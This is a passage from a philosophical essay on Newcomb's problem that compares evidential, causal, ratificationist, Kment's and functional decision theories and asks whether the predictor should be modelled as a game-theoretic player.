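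In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts could have influenced it, and Greene accepts that the experiment then no longer tests her theory. He also finds none of the existing success-first theories fully satisfactory. Under one of them, for example, an agent should take one box only if she resolved to do so before the prediction.

### What the argument means for the ex post test

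Someone who uses the ex post test in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes and expects to leave with about $11,000, even though she could see in advance that one-boxers average $990,000. She can't blame bad luck, because the low payoff was predictable. If she could have chosen what kind of person to be before the predictor examined her, she would have had a good reason to become a one-boxer.

But to conclude from this that she chose wrongly, her critic needs to compare what she gets by taking both boxes with what she would expect to get as a one-boxer. She rejects that comparison because the two figures assume different chances that the box is full. By her own comparison, taking one box would have left her $1,000 poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that any sensible decision theory is best by its own standard, and this applies to her theory as much as to evidential decision theory. So she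 can't use the extra $1,000 as independent support for the test.

She should not boast about the cases in which evidential decision theorists do badly, either. In Wells's problem, she would look at the light, take the box for free and gain $1,000 on average, because taking it for free is better whatever the box contains. In Weatherson's game, both announcements pass the test after tails. Once she has chosen Up, it scores 34 against 22 for Down, and once she has chosen Down, it scores 44 against 40 for Up. She might average 127 or 42, depending on which she picks.

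## The causal approach and the choice of starting probabilities

A causal decision theorist holds the contents of the opaque box fixed when she compares her options, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. An evidential decision theorist rejects that comparison, so the causal side needs an argument for it. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out one that goes back to Nozick. The agent would take both boxes if she knew that the opaque box held the million, and also if she knew that it was empty. Even without knowing which is true, she knows what a better-informed version of herself would choose, and it seems that she should choose the same.

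Evidential decision theorists agree that she should take both boxes when she can see inside them. They have to deny that this tells her what to do when she can't. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, makes the denial look bad. In this short play, Professor Evidentia wants a visitor, Neutra, to suffer as few electric shocks as possible. A week earlier, an accurate device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. If it predicted a shock, it left Neutra alone. Otherwise it made sure that she received 20 shocks that week. Neutra's total is then:

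| | Prediction: shock | Prediction: no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentia shocks her | 1 | 21 |
| Evidentia doesn't | 0 | 20 |

Evidentia expects a total of 1 if she shocks Neutra and 20 if she doesn't, so she reaches for the stun gun. Neutra remembers the previous week and begs her to stop. When Neutra offers to reveal what happened, Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would make the shock pointless. She then wouldn't give the shock, and the device would have predicted that.

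The play also has a scene about the other side, in which Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into special sockets that predict whether he will touch them. If a socket predicted a touch, it shocks him when he touches it and gives him a slightly worse shock when he doesn't. If it predicted no touch, it never shocks him, and it plays a pleasant tune if he touches it. Touching is better whichever prediction the socket made, so Causey touches every socket and gets a shock each time, while visitors walk past unharmed. Elga thinks the two professors face the same kind of problem, and that anyone who defends one of them has to explain why that professor seems irrational. One possible explanation is that readers picture an ordinary socket or smoke detector and don't fully believe the predictions.

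Huw Price and Yang Liu ask why causation should matter to rational choice at all, if it is an objective feature of the world. Spencer, reviewing the 2018 collection that contains their essay, suggests that a rational agent maximises her expectation of an option's actual value, which is what she would get if she chose it. Whatever the box holds, the actual value of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than that of taking it alone, so she can expect it to be higher without knowing either amount. Spencer leaves open whether this view of actual value is defensible, and an evidential decision theorist would dispute it.

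### Counterfactual probabilities

"What she would get if she chose it" is a counterfactual, and Gibbard and Harper built their 1978 theory on the probabilities of such claims. They called the evidential average "value", which measures how good the news of an act would be, and the counterfactual average "utility", which measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals. In Newcomb's problem, "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both, the million would be there" are each true exactly when the million is there, so the probability of each is the unconditional probability that the box is full.

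Gibbard and Harper's formula evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, not by what the act would cause, so the theory's name is slightly misleading. Kment describes a case in which you and Mary each have a button, and the first press of either one will make the world better tomorrow. You are certain that Mary will press hers tonight. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement; otherwise Mary will. The world will improve either way, and you don't care who causes it, so pressing is no better than not pressing, and the formula gives the same result.

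To apply the formula, we need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. On the standard account, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, we consider the possible situations in which she acts differently and choose the one most like the actual situation. Lewis thought that in this situation the past stays the same until just before the act, when a small violation of the laws of nature leads her to act differently. Events then follow the laws again. Someone who takes both boxes can therefore say that the prediction would have been the same if she had taken only one. The small violation causes no difficulty in Newcomb's problem, but it does when the agent bets on the laws themselves.

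### Dependency hypotheses and the game theorist's formula

Lewis's own formula, from 1981, moves the counterfactuals into the columns, which he called dependency hypotheses. If we allow for the chance that someone watches her choose and then empties the box if she takes both, a two-box problem might have these three:

| | Full whatever she does | Full only if she takes one box | Empty whatever she does |
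|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Let q be the probability of the first column and w the probability of the second. Taking one box scores 1,000,000(q + w) and taking both scores 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking one box is better if w is above 0.001. In Newcomb's problem w is zero, because the predictor has already filled the boxes. But a causal decision theorist who thought the chance of such trickery was above one in a thousand should take one box.

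The middle column corresponds to the strategy "copy Ann" in the prisoner's dilemma where Bob moves second. If K stands for a column, Lewis's score is Σ P(K) × u(A, K), and replacing K with s gives the game theorist's formula. Lewis's columns are dependency hypotheses, which cover how nature would respond as well as what a strategy covers, namely how another player would respond to what he observes.

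Skyrms's version separates the two kinds of uncertainty. He lets K describe the factors outside the agent's influence and C the factors she may influence, and scores an option as

Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × u(A, C, K)]

The bracket is the average payoff in a cell when chance affects the result. Game theorists also calculate this average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's formula agrees with this one if the utilities in his cells are such averages.

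Game theory's formula gives the causal answer when two people who think exactly alike play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each regards her own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates, while a player who uses the same probability in both rows defects. But in most games a player's choice is no evidence about the others' choices, so the evidential formula gives the same scores as the plain one, and we can't tell from ordinary practice which theory game theorists hold. They need causal judgments to decide what can be a column, but the formula itself contains only plain probabilities and doesn't specify when the player should have them.

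Stalnaker, whose 1972 letter introduced the counterfactual formula, returned to the subject in "Game Theory and Decision Theory (Causal and Evidential)" (2018). According to Spencer, the chapter explores the causal structure of game theory and what game theory might contribute to the unstable problems that seem to make trouble for causal decision theory. Stalnaker also recalls his first reaction to Newcomb's problem, in a passage that Fusco quotes in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024). He thought it obvious that one should take both boxes, and he saw no mystery in a predictor who was right 90% of the time, since the predictor could forecast "both" for nearly everyone. All three approaches recommend taking both boxes against such a predictor, because the agent's choice doesn't change her probabilities. Neal's version of the problem rules out this kind of predictor.

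### Schwarz's black and white boxes

Simple causal decision theory uses the agent's prior probabilities. In Newcomb's problem it doesn't matter whether she uses these or her post-choice probabilities, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better on either. The problem of the white and black boxes, which comes from Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, shows how much it can matter elsewhere. The full payoffs are:

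| | Prediction: black | Prediction: white |
|---|---|---|
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 |
| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 |

If the agent starts out thinking the two predictions equally likely, the white box is worth $500,000.50 and the black box 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $501. Under simple causal decision theory, she should therefore open the white box, and the same holds unless she starts out more than 99.9% sure that the predictor forecast white.

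Suppose the predictor never errs. Once she has chosen white, she is certain that he forecast white, so the white box holds $1 and the black one $1,000. White fails the ex post test. If she chooses black instead, she is certain that the black box holds $2 and the white one $1,000,000, so black fails too. Both choices can fail even if the predictor sometimes errs. White fails as long as he is wrong about fewer than one in a thousand of the people who choose it.

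An evidential decision theorist compares $1 from the white box with $2 from the black box and opens the black box. Schwarz thinks this is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because as she reaches for the $2 she is correctly certain that the white box holds a million. He doesn't expect to convince anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He thinks opening the white box is no better, since an agent who decides to do so knows that the black box holds far more.

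### Why causal theorists disagree about the ex post test

The case for causal decision theory doesn't favour prior probabilities over post-choice ones. The contents of the boxes are the same whichever one the agent opens, so she should apply the same probabilities to both rows. She can do this with either prior or post-choice probabilities. If a reliable witness told her that the predictor had forecast white, any causal decision theorist would want her to take that into account. Choosing white gives her equally good evidence of that forecast, and she can foresee that it will. A causal theorist may therefore want to add the ex post test to her theory.

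Fusco accepts a version of it. In her view, an agent should, if possible, choose an option whose causal expected utility is at least as high as any other's once the agent is certain that she will choose it. Fusco finds similar views in Harper, Paul Weirich, Brad Armendt and an early paper by James Joyce.

Other causal theorists reject this requirement, and Joyce later argued against it for problems where every option undermines itself. In Schwarz's example, no option passes the test, so the agent has nothing to choose, whereas simple causal decision theory selects a box. Another objection is that the only option that passes can be a bad one, as in Skyrms's shell game. The same happens in Schwarz's example if the agent may also open neither box and receive one cent, and the predictor leaves both boxes empty when he foresees this. Opening neither is then the only option that passes, even though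 opening a box would guarantee her at least a dollar if the predictor is perfect.

A causal theorist might also object that an agent who is still deliberating hasn't chosen yet, so she should go by the evidence she already has. I think this is the weakest of the three objections, because she knows before choosing what her choice would reveal. The other two show that the test can't be the whole of a decision theory, but they don't show that she should ignore this information. Skyrms, for example, uses it to revise the agent's probabilities while she deliberates.

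### A bet on the past

Both approaches keep the probabilities of the states the same from row to row. Arif Ahmed devised bets in which it is unclear whether one may do this. In the version Kment discusses, the agent is certain of determinism, the view that the state of the universe at any time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens. She can raise her arm or not, and each option is a bet on this proposition:

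P: Yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that she doesn't raise her arm.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

She can't influence the past or the laws, so P looks like a state. If p is its probability, the expected payoff in dollars is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 for raising her arm and p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 for not raising it. Raising is $9 better whatever p is. The ex post test gives the same answer, as it always does when one option dominates. Once she has chosen to raise her arm, she is certain that P is false, in which case raising it loses $1 and not raising it would lose $10.

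But she knows in advance that if she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she doesn't, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she shouldn't raise it. Kment agrees, and compares raising it to betting that you aren't making that very bet.

You can consistently take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuse to raise your arm here. A 99% accurate predictor sometimes errs, so you may win $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. But you can't win the $10, because you would have to raise your arm when the past and the laws of nature guarantee that you don't. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, you would win it only through a small violation of laws that you are certain hold.

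A causal theorist could use a different account, on which the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. P would then depend on what she does, and under the counterfactual formula she should not raise her arm. But Kment shows that this account also fails, using a similar bet. The new bet is on a proposition that combines yesterday's actual state with whatever the laws would be, so the proposition doesn't depend on her choice if the laws don't. With the same payoffs, the formula again implies that she should raise her arm, and she loses a dollar.

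### Elga's challenge and Fusco's defence

Causal decision theorists are inclined to accept two claims. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of a deterministic theory, you must say "yes" when someone asks whether it is true. The second is that if taking both boxes causally dominates taking one, you must take both. Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no "suppositional" theory allows both claims. A suppositional theory scores an option by the probabilities that result from supposing the agent takes it, as the evidential and counterfactual theories both do.

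In Fusco's presentation of the proof, D is the deterministic theory, and H is the proposition that the past was in a state that, given D, leads to you raising your arm. The first bet pays k for raising your arm if D is true, and k for not raising it if D is false. The second bet is a Newcomb problem, in which you get a large prize m if H is true, whatever you do, and a small prize t for not raising your arm. The desired answers are to raise your arm in the first bet and not to raise it in the second.

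Under D, you raise your arm exactly when H is true. Supposing that you raise it therefore rules out "D but not H", and supposing that you don't rules out "H and D". The letters stand for the other probabilities:

| Supposing that you | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raise your arm | a | b | 0 | c |
| don't raise it | 0 | d | e | f |

In the first bet, the score is ka for raising and k(d + f) for not raising, so raising is better only if a is greater than d + f. In the second, the score is m(a + b) for raising and md + t for not raising. Not raising must be better however small t is compared with m, so a + b must be no greater than d. Together, these conditions require a to be both greater than d and no greater than d, which is impossible.

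Fusco replies that the proof uses one set of probabilities for two problems with different prizes. The prizes affect what the agent expects to do, which affects what she thinks D predicts. In the first problem, she becomes confident that she will raise her arm, and so that H is true if D is. In the second, she becomes confident of the opposite. An agent can therefore start both problems with the same probabilities but have different ones by the time she acts.

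Fusco argues that facing both bets at once is a third problem, with the payoffs added together. Not raising her arm now dominates only if t is greater than k, so causal decision theory doesn't always require it. If t is $1,000 and k is $2,000, and she is confident enough of D, she can give up the $1,000 for the likely $2,000. If k is only $100, she should keep her arm down.

Fusco has found a gap in the proof, but changing the starting probabilities doesn't fill it. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of D and has decided to raise her arm in the first problem. She is then at least 90% sure that H and D are both true. To evaluate not raising it, she has to move that 90% to other possibilities. Not raising it would probably have lost, as desired, if she keeps D and changes the past, but it would probably have won if she keeps the past and gives up D.

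In the second problem, after deciding not to raise her arm, the agent has to do the reverse, keeping the past and giving up D, because if she kept D, raising her arm would probably have brought the large prize. So she gets both desired answers only if she holds the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second. Fusco denies that her approach has to specify whether the past or the laws would have been different, but the agent's scores depend on which one the agent holds fixed.

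The plain formula avoids the contradiction in another way. If neither choice is evidence about D, then at 90% confidence in D, raising scores 0.9k in the first bet and not raising scores 0.1k, while in the second bet not raising dominates. These are the desired answers, whether she uses her prior or her post-choice probabilities. But in the row for not raising, the formula may give weight to "H and D", which can't be true if she doesn't raise her arm. Giving weight to an impossible combination also makes her lose a dollar in the bet on the past. Someone who likes the plain formula's answers to Elga's questions has to explain why this is allowed in one case but not the other, or accept the loss.

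Joyce responds to a bet like Ahmed's by denying that the agent has a real choice if the laws and the past determine what she does. She should therefore consider only the possibility that they don't. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism true | Determinism false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

Joyce's reasoning implies that someone nearly certain of determinism should look only at the right column and bet against determinism to gain a dollar.

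### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment himself proposes holding fixed every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. To score an option, the agent first assumes that these facts allow her to take it. In the bet on the past, they allow her to raise her arm only if P is false, so raising it is worth −$1. They allow her not to raise it only if P is true, so not raising it is worth $1.

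This rule gives the same scores as evidential decision theory if the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and the same scores as the counterfactual formula if she is certain that they leave both options open. If she is unsure, it gives a weighted average of the two. Kment therefore has to reject dominance as a general rule, and he thinks the bet on the past is a reason to reject it anyway.

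Under Kment's rule, the answer to Elga's first question isn't always "yes". Suppose an agent has to assert or deny a deterministic theory. She thinks it 60% likely that the theory is true and determines that she will deny it, 10% likely that it is true and determines that she will assert it, and 30% likely that it is false and leaves her free to do either. So she is 70% sure that the theory is true. But when she considers asserting it, she sets aside the 60%, which leaves a 25% chance (10 in 40) that she would be right. When she considers denying it, she sets aside the 10%, and the chance is about 33% (30 in 90). Kment accepts that she should deny it.

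For Newcomb's problem, Kment considers an agent who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the facts leave her choice open, taking one box scores 500,000 and taking both scores 501,000. These scores stay the same if she thinks the facts give one option a chance of 99%, 99.9% or 99.99%. When she becomes certain that the facts determine her choice, the scores jump to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment answers that the jump is less surprising given that her probabilities, conditional on her being able to take an option, jump at the same point. That explains the jump, but it will reassure only those who already accept that she should assume each option is possible when she scores it.

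The weighted average is also very sensitive to small probabilities of determinism. Suppose the agent thinks determinism is 10% likely, that she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the million has a 50% chance of being there if determinism is false. Kment's formula then gives about 525,800 for taking one box and about 475,200 for taking both. With these payoffs, she should take one box if she thinks determinism is more than about 0.2% likely.

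## Whether a predictor should be treated as another player

Game theorists usually work out what a player should expect from her opponent by looking at the opponent's payoffs. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a record of accurate forecasts but no payoffs. To turn the problem into a game, we have to give him some, and the simplest choice is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With the agent's payoff first in each cell, the game is:

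| | Demon: one box | Demon: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000, 0 | 1,000, 1 |

Suppose the agent and the Demon move without seeing each other's choice, and he does best when he predicts correctly. If she takes both boxes and he predicts it, neither can gain by changing their choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, even if the players may randomise, because taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, whatever he predicts. She therefore never takes just one, and he does best to predict "both".

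In the general table, where Up yields a or b and Down yields c or d, the Demon would change any wrong prediction, so an equilibrium in which nobody randomises must have a correct one. Up and a prediction of Up form an equilibrium if a is at least as high as c, and Down and a prediction of Down form one if d is at least as high as b. These are the conditions in the column shortcut for the ex post test. Ties aside, the options chosen in these equilibria are therefore the ones that pass the test against a near-perfect predictor.

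How close to perfect the Demon must be depends on the payoffs. In the earlier example, where Up yields 11 or 0 and Down yields 10 or 1,000, Up and a prediction of Up form an equilibrium, even though Up fails the test against a 99% accurate predictor. The Demon never errs in the equilibrium, so the game leaves out the 1% chance of error that makes Up fail.

The Demon in the coin-and-signal game is a player of this kind, but Weatherson still has to stipulate that he guesses at random when he has no information or the agent surprises him. The payoffs don't imply this, because a Demon with no information is right half the time whatever he guesses. If he always guessed heads when uninformed or surprised, an agent who announces Up in both cases would average 40 instead of 127, slightly less than the evidential decision theorist's 42.

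### Committing before the prediction

The answer changes if the agent moves first and the Demon sees what she does. He then has four strategies, like Bob when he moved second in the prisoner's dilemma, and her payoffs are:

| | Match her choice | Always "one box" | Always "both" | Predict the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

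Only the first strategy makes the Demon right whatever she does. If she is sure that he will use it, one box is worth 1,000,000 to her and both boxes are worth 1,000. She therefore reaches the evidential answer using the plain formula, with the same probabilities in both rows.

This game has another equilibrium, in which she takes both boxes and he always predicts "both", since neither gains by changing strategy alone. But his strategy commits him to predicting "both" even after he sees her take one box, when he would do better to predict "one box". Game theorists usually exclude such strategies by requiring "subgame perfection", meaning that each player's strategy must be best from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach.

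In Newcomb's problem, the agent could move first by binding herself to take one box before the predictor examines her. A causal decision theorist would do so, because the binding would influence the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, she would pay up to $979,000 for it, the difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers expect. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one box at this stage should. He adds that this would turn her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. Her future self would have no decision left to make, so the value of the commitment doesn't settle what an unbound agent should do once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

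Neal therefore requires that the participant have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since any thinking she did earlier might have influenced the prediction. He reports that a 2011 paper by Spohn treats the decision as made before the prediction, even if the participant first considers the question afterwards, because considering it only reveals a view she already held. On Spohn's account, the participant has in effect moved first. Neal objects that people can reconsider their views and reach quite different conclusions.

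### Two games or one?

Newcomb's story doesn't quite match either game. As in the game with simultaneous moves, the agent can't see the prediction when she chooses, and her choice doesn't cause it. But a player in that game knows nothing about his opponent's choice except what he can infer from the payoffs, whereas the predictor has examined the agent and has been right 99% of the time.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that the two verdicts belong to two different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Let y be the choice and g the prediction. Fearful writes their joint probability as

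P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

He controls P(y), and the predictor controls P(g | y), which is his accuracy. Fearful therefore does best to take one box. Realist writes

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

He controls P(y), the predictor controls P(g), and neither affects the other. Realist does best to take both.

Nobody can play both games at once. If the choice and the prediction are independent, the predictor predicts two-boxing equally often for two-boxers and one-boxers. If he predicts it 70% of the time, he is right about 70% of the two-boxers and 30% of the one-boxers. The two figures always add up to 100%, so he can't be 99% right about each group. Wolpert and Benford prove that the same conflict arises for any accuracy above 50%, unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. They conclude that the paradox disappears once someone specifies the game.

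Wolpert and Benford's analysis doesn't specify when anything happens, so it applies equally if the "prediction" comes after the choice, or even if the predictor simply watches the agent choose. Fearful would then be assuming that the predictor can see his choice, while Realist would be assuming that he can hide his own choice from the predictor. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that, in conventional game theory, Fearful's game would need two stages, in which the agent moves first and the predictor observes her, and that this contradicts Newcomb's story.

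Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of the problem, the predictor's skill. A prediction can be correlated with a choice that doesn't cause it. This objection seems right, because a two-boxer need not assume that the choice and the prediction are independent. Someone who applies the ex post test to one box is 99% confident that the opaque box is full, which she could not be if they were independent. She still prefers both boxes, because she thinks the contents would have been the same whichever option she took. We can't tell from the joint probability of choice and prediction whether she is right, since we can always factor it in either order. Wolpert and Benford make a causal assumption when they decide what each player controls, although they say they don't need the notion of causality.

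The simultaneous game thus has the right causal structure but omits the predictor's evidence about the agent. If she moves first instead, her choice and the prediction are correlated as they should be, but only because her choice causes the prediction.

### If the prediction would have been different

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Fourny drops Nash's assumption that the other players would keep their strategies if one player changed hers. He and his co-authors had called this a "two-boxer" assumption in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014). He instead assumes that the prediction would still have been correct if the agent had chosen differently. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000.

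With a perfect predictor, these are also the evidential figures, but Fourny's weights are probabilities of counterfactuals. He follows the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy in distinguishing causal independence from counterfactual independence. His example is a pair of measurements on two entangled particles, where neither measurement affects the other, but if one had been different, the other would have been too. Fourny also considers Newcomb's problem underspecified, because it leaves open whether the prediction would have stayed the same or stayed correct if the player had chosen differently.

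Fourny aims to extend Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. Hofstadter thought that rational players in identical positions must reach the same conclusion, so in a prisoner's dilemma they need only compare both cooperating with both defecting. For games where the positions differ, Fourny crosses out every outcome that gives some player less than she could guarantee herself, then repeats this with the outcomes that remain.

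In the Demon's game, the agent can guarantee herself 1,000 by taking both boxes, which eliminates the outcome where she takes one box and gets nothing. Among the remaining outcomes, taking one box always gives her 1,000,000 and predicting "both" always gives the Demon 1. These two guarantees eliminate the outcome where she gets only 1,000 and the one where the Demon is wrong. The only outcome left is the one where she takes one box and the Demon predicts it correctly.

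But Fourny's theory excludes ties, and this Demon is indifferent between correctly predicting one-boxing and correctly predicting two-boxing. If he even slightly preferred correctly predicting two-boxing, the second round would eliminate every outcome. The result would depend on a preference that Newcomb's story doesn't give him.

A two-boxer will reject Fourny's counterfactual because whether the million was in the box was settled before she chose. To make the counterfactual easier to understand, Fourny suggests that the agent may be unable to tell whether she is really choosing or is a simulation inside the predictor. Neal takes that possibility literally. He thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If minds are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, as functionalists hold, he thinks the simulation would be conscious too.

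Let s be the agent's probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about how much the real participant receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add the million. If she is the real participant, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when

1,000,000 × s > 1,000 × (1 − s)

which holds whenever s is above 1/1,001. Neal concludes that both causal and evidential decision theory recommend one box here. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several of them, he shows that the participant may do best to choose at random. None of this requires the real participant's choice to affect the past, because the simulated choice comes before the prediction and causes it.

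Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, make a smaller change to game theory. Their players believe that others may detect an intention to switch strategies and respond by switching too. In the general version, what a player would expect others to do if she switched can be completely different from what she expects them to do now. In a restricted version, the two expectations can differ by at most ε, so she assigns only a small probability to others noticing.

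In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Ann gets 3 if both players cooperate, 4 if she alone defects and 1 if both defect. Suppose both plan to cooperate, and Ann thinks that if she switched to defecting, Bob would notice with probability ε and defect too. Her expected payoff from defecting is then 4 − 3ε, so cooperating is at least as good if ε is 1/3 or more. *Translucent Players* (2014) uses beliefs of this kind to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas.

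In Newcomb's problem the threshold is much lower. If the Demon has predicted that the agent will take one box and she is about to do so, switching to both is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000ε, which is less than 1,000,000 when ε is above 0.001. The causal theorist's table has the same threshold when it includes a small chance that someone empties the box if she takes both. In both cases she allows for the possibility that her behaviour affects what is in the box. Newcomb's story rules this out, because the predictor has finished before she starts to choose.

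### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theorists agree that the agent's physical act has no effect on the box, but they ask what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat that procedure as a mathematical function from beliefs and goals to an act, and assume that the predictor has an accurate model of it.

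Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336, the other will too unless something has gone wrong. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds only when two systems compute the same function, so not every correlation counts. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't compute anybody's decision, so a functional decision theorist would smoke. The same agent would take one box, because the predictor does compute the agent's decision.

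Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with two offers to a causal decision theorist. One, made before the prediction, would bind her to take only one box. The other, made before the cancer spreads, would bind her not to smoke. She would accept only the first, because the second would not help her. They think a functional decision theorist can get the benefit of the first offer without binding herself.

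In game terms, she treats herself as the first mover even when she starts thinking after the Demon has finished. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make this precise by distinguishing an agent's decision D from the rule that produces it. They write the rule as D̃ and use Judea Pearl's "do" for setting a variable from outside. The three theories then score an option as:

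- Evidential: the expected utility given D = d and what the agent has observed
- Causal: the expected utility given do(D = d) and what the agent has observed
- Functional: the expected utility given do(D̃ = d̃)

In Newcomb's problem, setting the rule changes both the prediction and the decision, while setting only the decision does not change the prediction. The last formula also leaves out what the agent has observed, so a functional decision theorist takes one box even when both boxes are transparent and she can see the million.

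Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality much as Greene does. They grant that anyone can invent a predictor who rewards a bad theory, such as "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet", but say Newcomb's predictor isn't like that. Levinstein and Soares (2020) go further in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presenting a problem in which they consider a causally dominated option the best one.

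The calculators also illustrate a difficulty with the theory. Someone who considers taking both boxes has to suppose that her function gives a different output. But if the function is fixed and outputs "one box", this is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something else, and we need an account of what else would then be different. It is also unclear how similar a predictor's model must be to count as computing the same function. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he thinks the theory is wrong. Weatherson has a different worry about such theories, which is most serious when the agent knows that a generally reliable predictor has made a mistake. It is then hard to see why she should still choose as if the prediction would match her choice.

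*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that the definitions in functional decision theory (FDT) may have problems but argues that well-defined versions can be built. It also argues that decision theory starts to become game theory when a predictor forecasts what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. For example, a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay has a goal, and he has a reason to leave someone alone if that person has a reputation for refusing.

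### A Demon with no preferences

Newcomb's predictor, the Demon, has no such goal. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that a solution to a game is a prediction of what each player will do if they are all rational. We don't need to predict the Demon that way, because his record already gives the probability of each forecast given the agent's choice. The payoffs of 1 and 0 are added to the story, and other payoffs would fit the name "Demon" just as well.

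Some writers treat the predictor as an opponent who loses whatever the agent gains. In Newcomb's problem this makes no difference to her choice, since taking both boxes is better for her whatever he predicts. It does matter in a game where Up pays her 11 if he predicts Up and 0 if he predicts Down, while Down pays her 10 if he predicts Up and 1,000 if he predicts Down. If the predictor wants to be right, this game has two pure equilibria, one for each option. If he is hostile, it has no pure equilibrium. When he expects Up, he predicts Down to leave her with 0, and when he expects Down, he predicts Up to leave her with 10. In either case, she would then do better by switching.

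The payoffs also give the Demon a motive to predict correctly without giving him any skill at it. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the agent takes both boxes and the Demon predicts "both". A Demon who predicted "both" for everyone would do equally well there, even if he couldn't recognise a one-boxer. An evidential decision theorist can fairly complain that the equilibrium leaves out the fact she cares about most, that 99% of one-boxers find the million. The ex post test does use that fact when testing one-boxing, and one-boxing still fails the test.

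A player's strategy has to be a best response given the payoffs, but a predictor doesn't have to respond to incentives. If he works from a brain scan or a statistical formula, paying him more for correct forecasts of one-boxing won't change what he predicts.

Random choices bring out the difference most clearly. Suppose the agent publicly commits to a device with a 51% chance of taking one box and a 49% chance of taking both. A Demon who gets 1 for being right does best to predict one box, so he fills the opaque box, and she expects

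0.51 × 1,000,000 + 0.49 × 1,001,000 = 1,000,490

Randomising in this way is better for her than committing to one box for certain. But Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if he expects her to randomise, so she expects only 0.49 × $1,000 = $490. We could represent him as a player by giving him a third prediction, "she will randomise", and a payoff for getting it right, but only because we already know from the story how he treats people who randomise.

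A Demon who randomises his own predictions is harder to reconcile with the story. He will mix two predictions only if each is equally likely to be right, so the agent must be choosing each option half the time, and the Demon is then right only 50% of the time instead of 99%. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz distinguishes predictors who can foresee the result of a coin toss, the outcome of the agent's own indecision, both or neither, and finds that the comparison between causal and evidential decision theory depends on the type of predictor. In ordinary game theory, players may know the probabilities in each other's mixed strategies, but they can't foresee the outcome of the randomisation.

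### The Demon as part of nature

Wolpert and Benford call a player with only one available strategy a "Nature" player. Such a player needs no payoffs, because he has nothing to choose. If the Demon is a Nature player, his forecast is a state that the agent is unsure about, and his accuracy determines how her choice should change the probability of that state.

The ex post test gives the same results whether or not we treat the predictor as a player. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes still passes and taking one fails, because the calculation uses only the agent's payoffs and the probabilities she has after choosing. Against a near-perfect predictor, she can still find the passing options by looking for the highest payoff in each column. Committing early also remains valuable, provided the commitment affects whatever the Demon bases his forecast on. A causal decision theorist would pay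 for a commitment that a brain scanner could detect, even though a scanner has no preferences.

If the predictor is a scanner, the chooser can no longer ask what a rational Demon would conclude if she surprised him, because a scanner's response depends only on how it works. Weatherson notes that in some signalling games, the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps could say something definite about how a player would respond to a surprise by considering what that player should believe.

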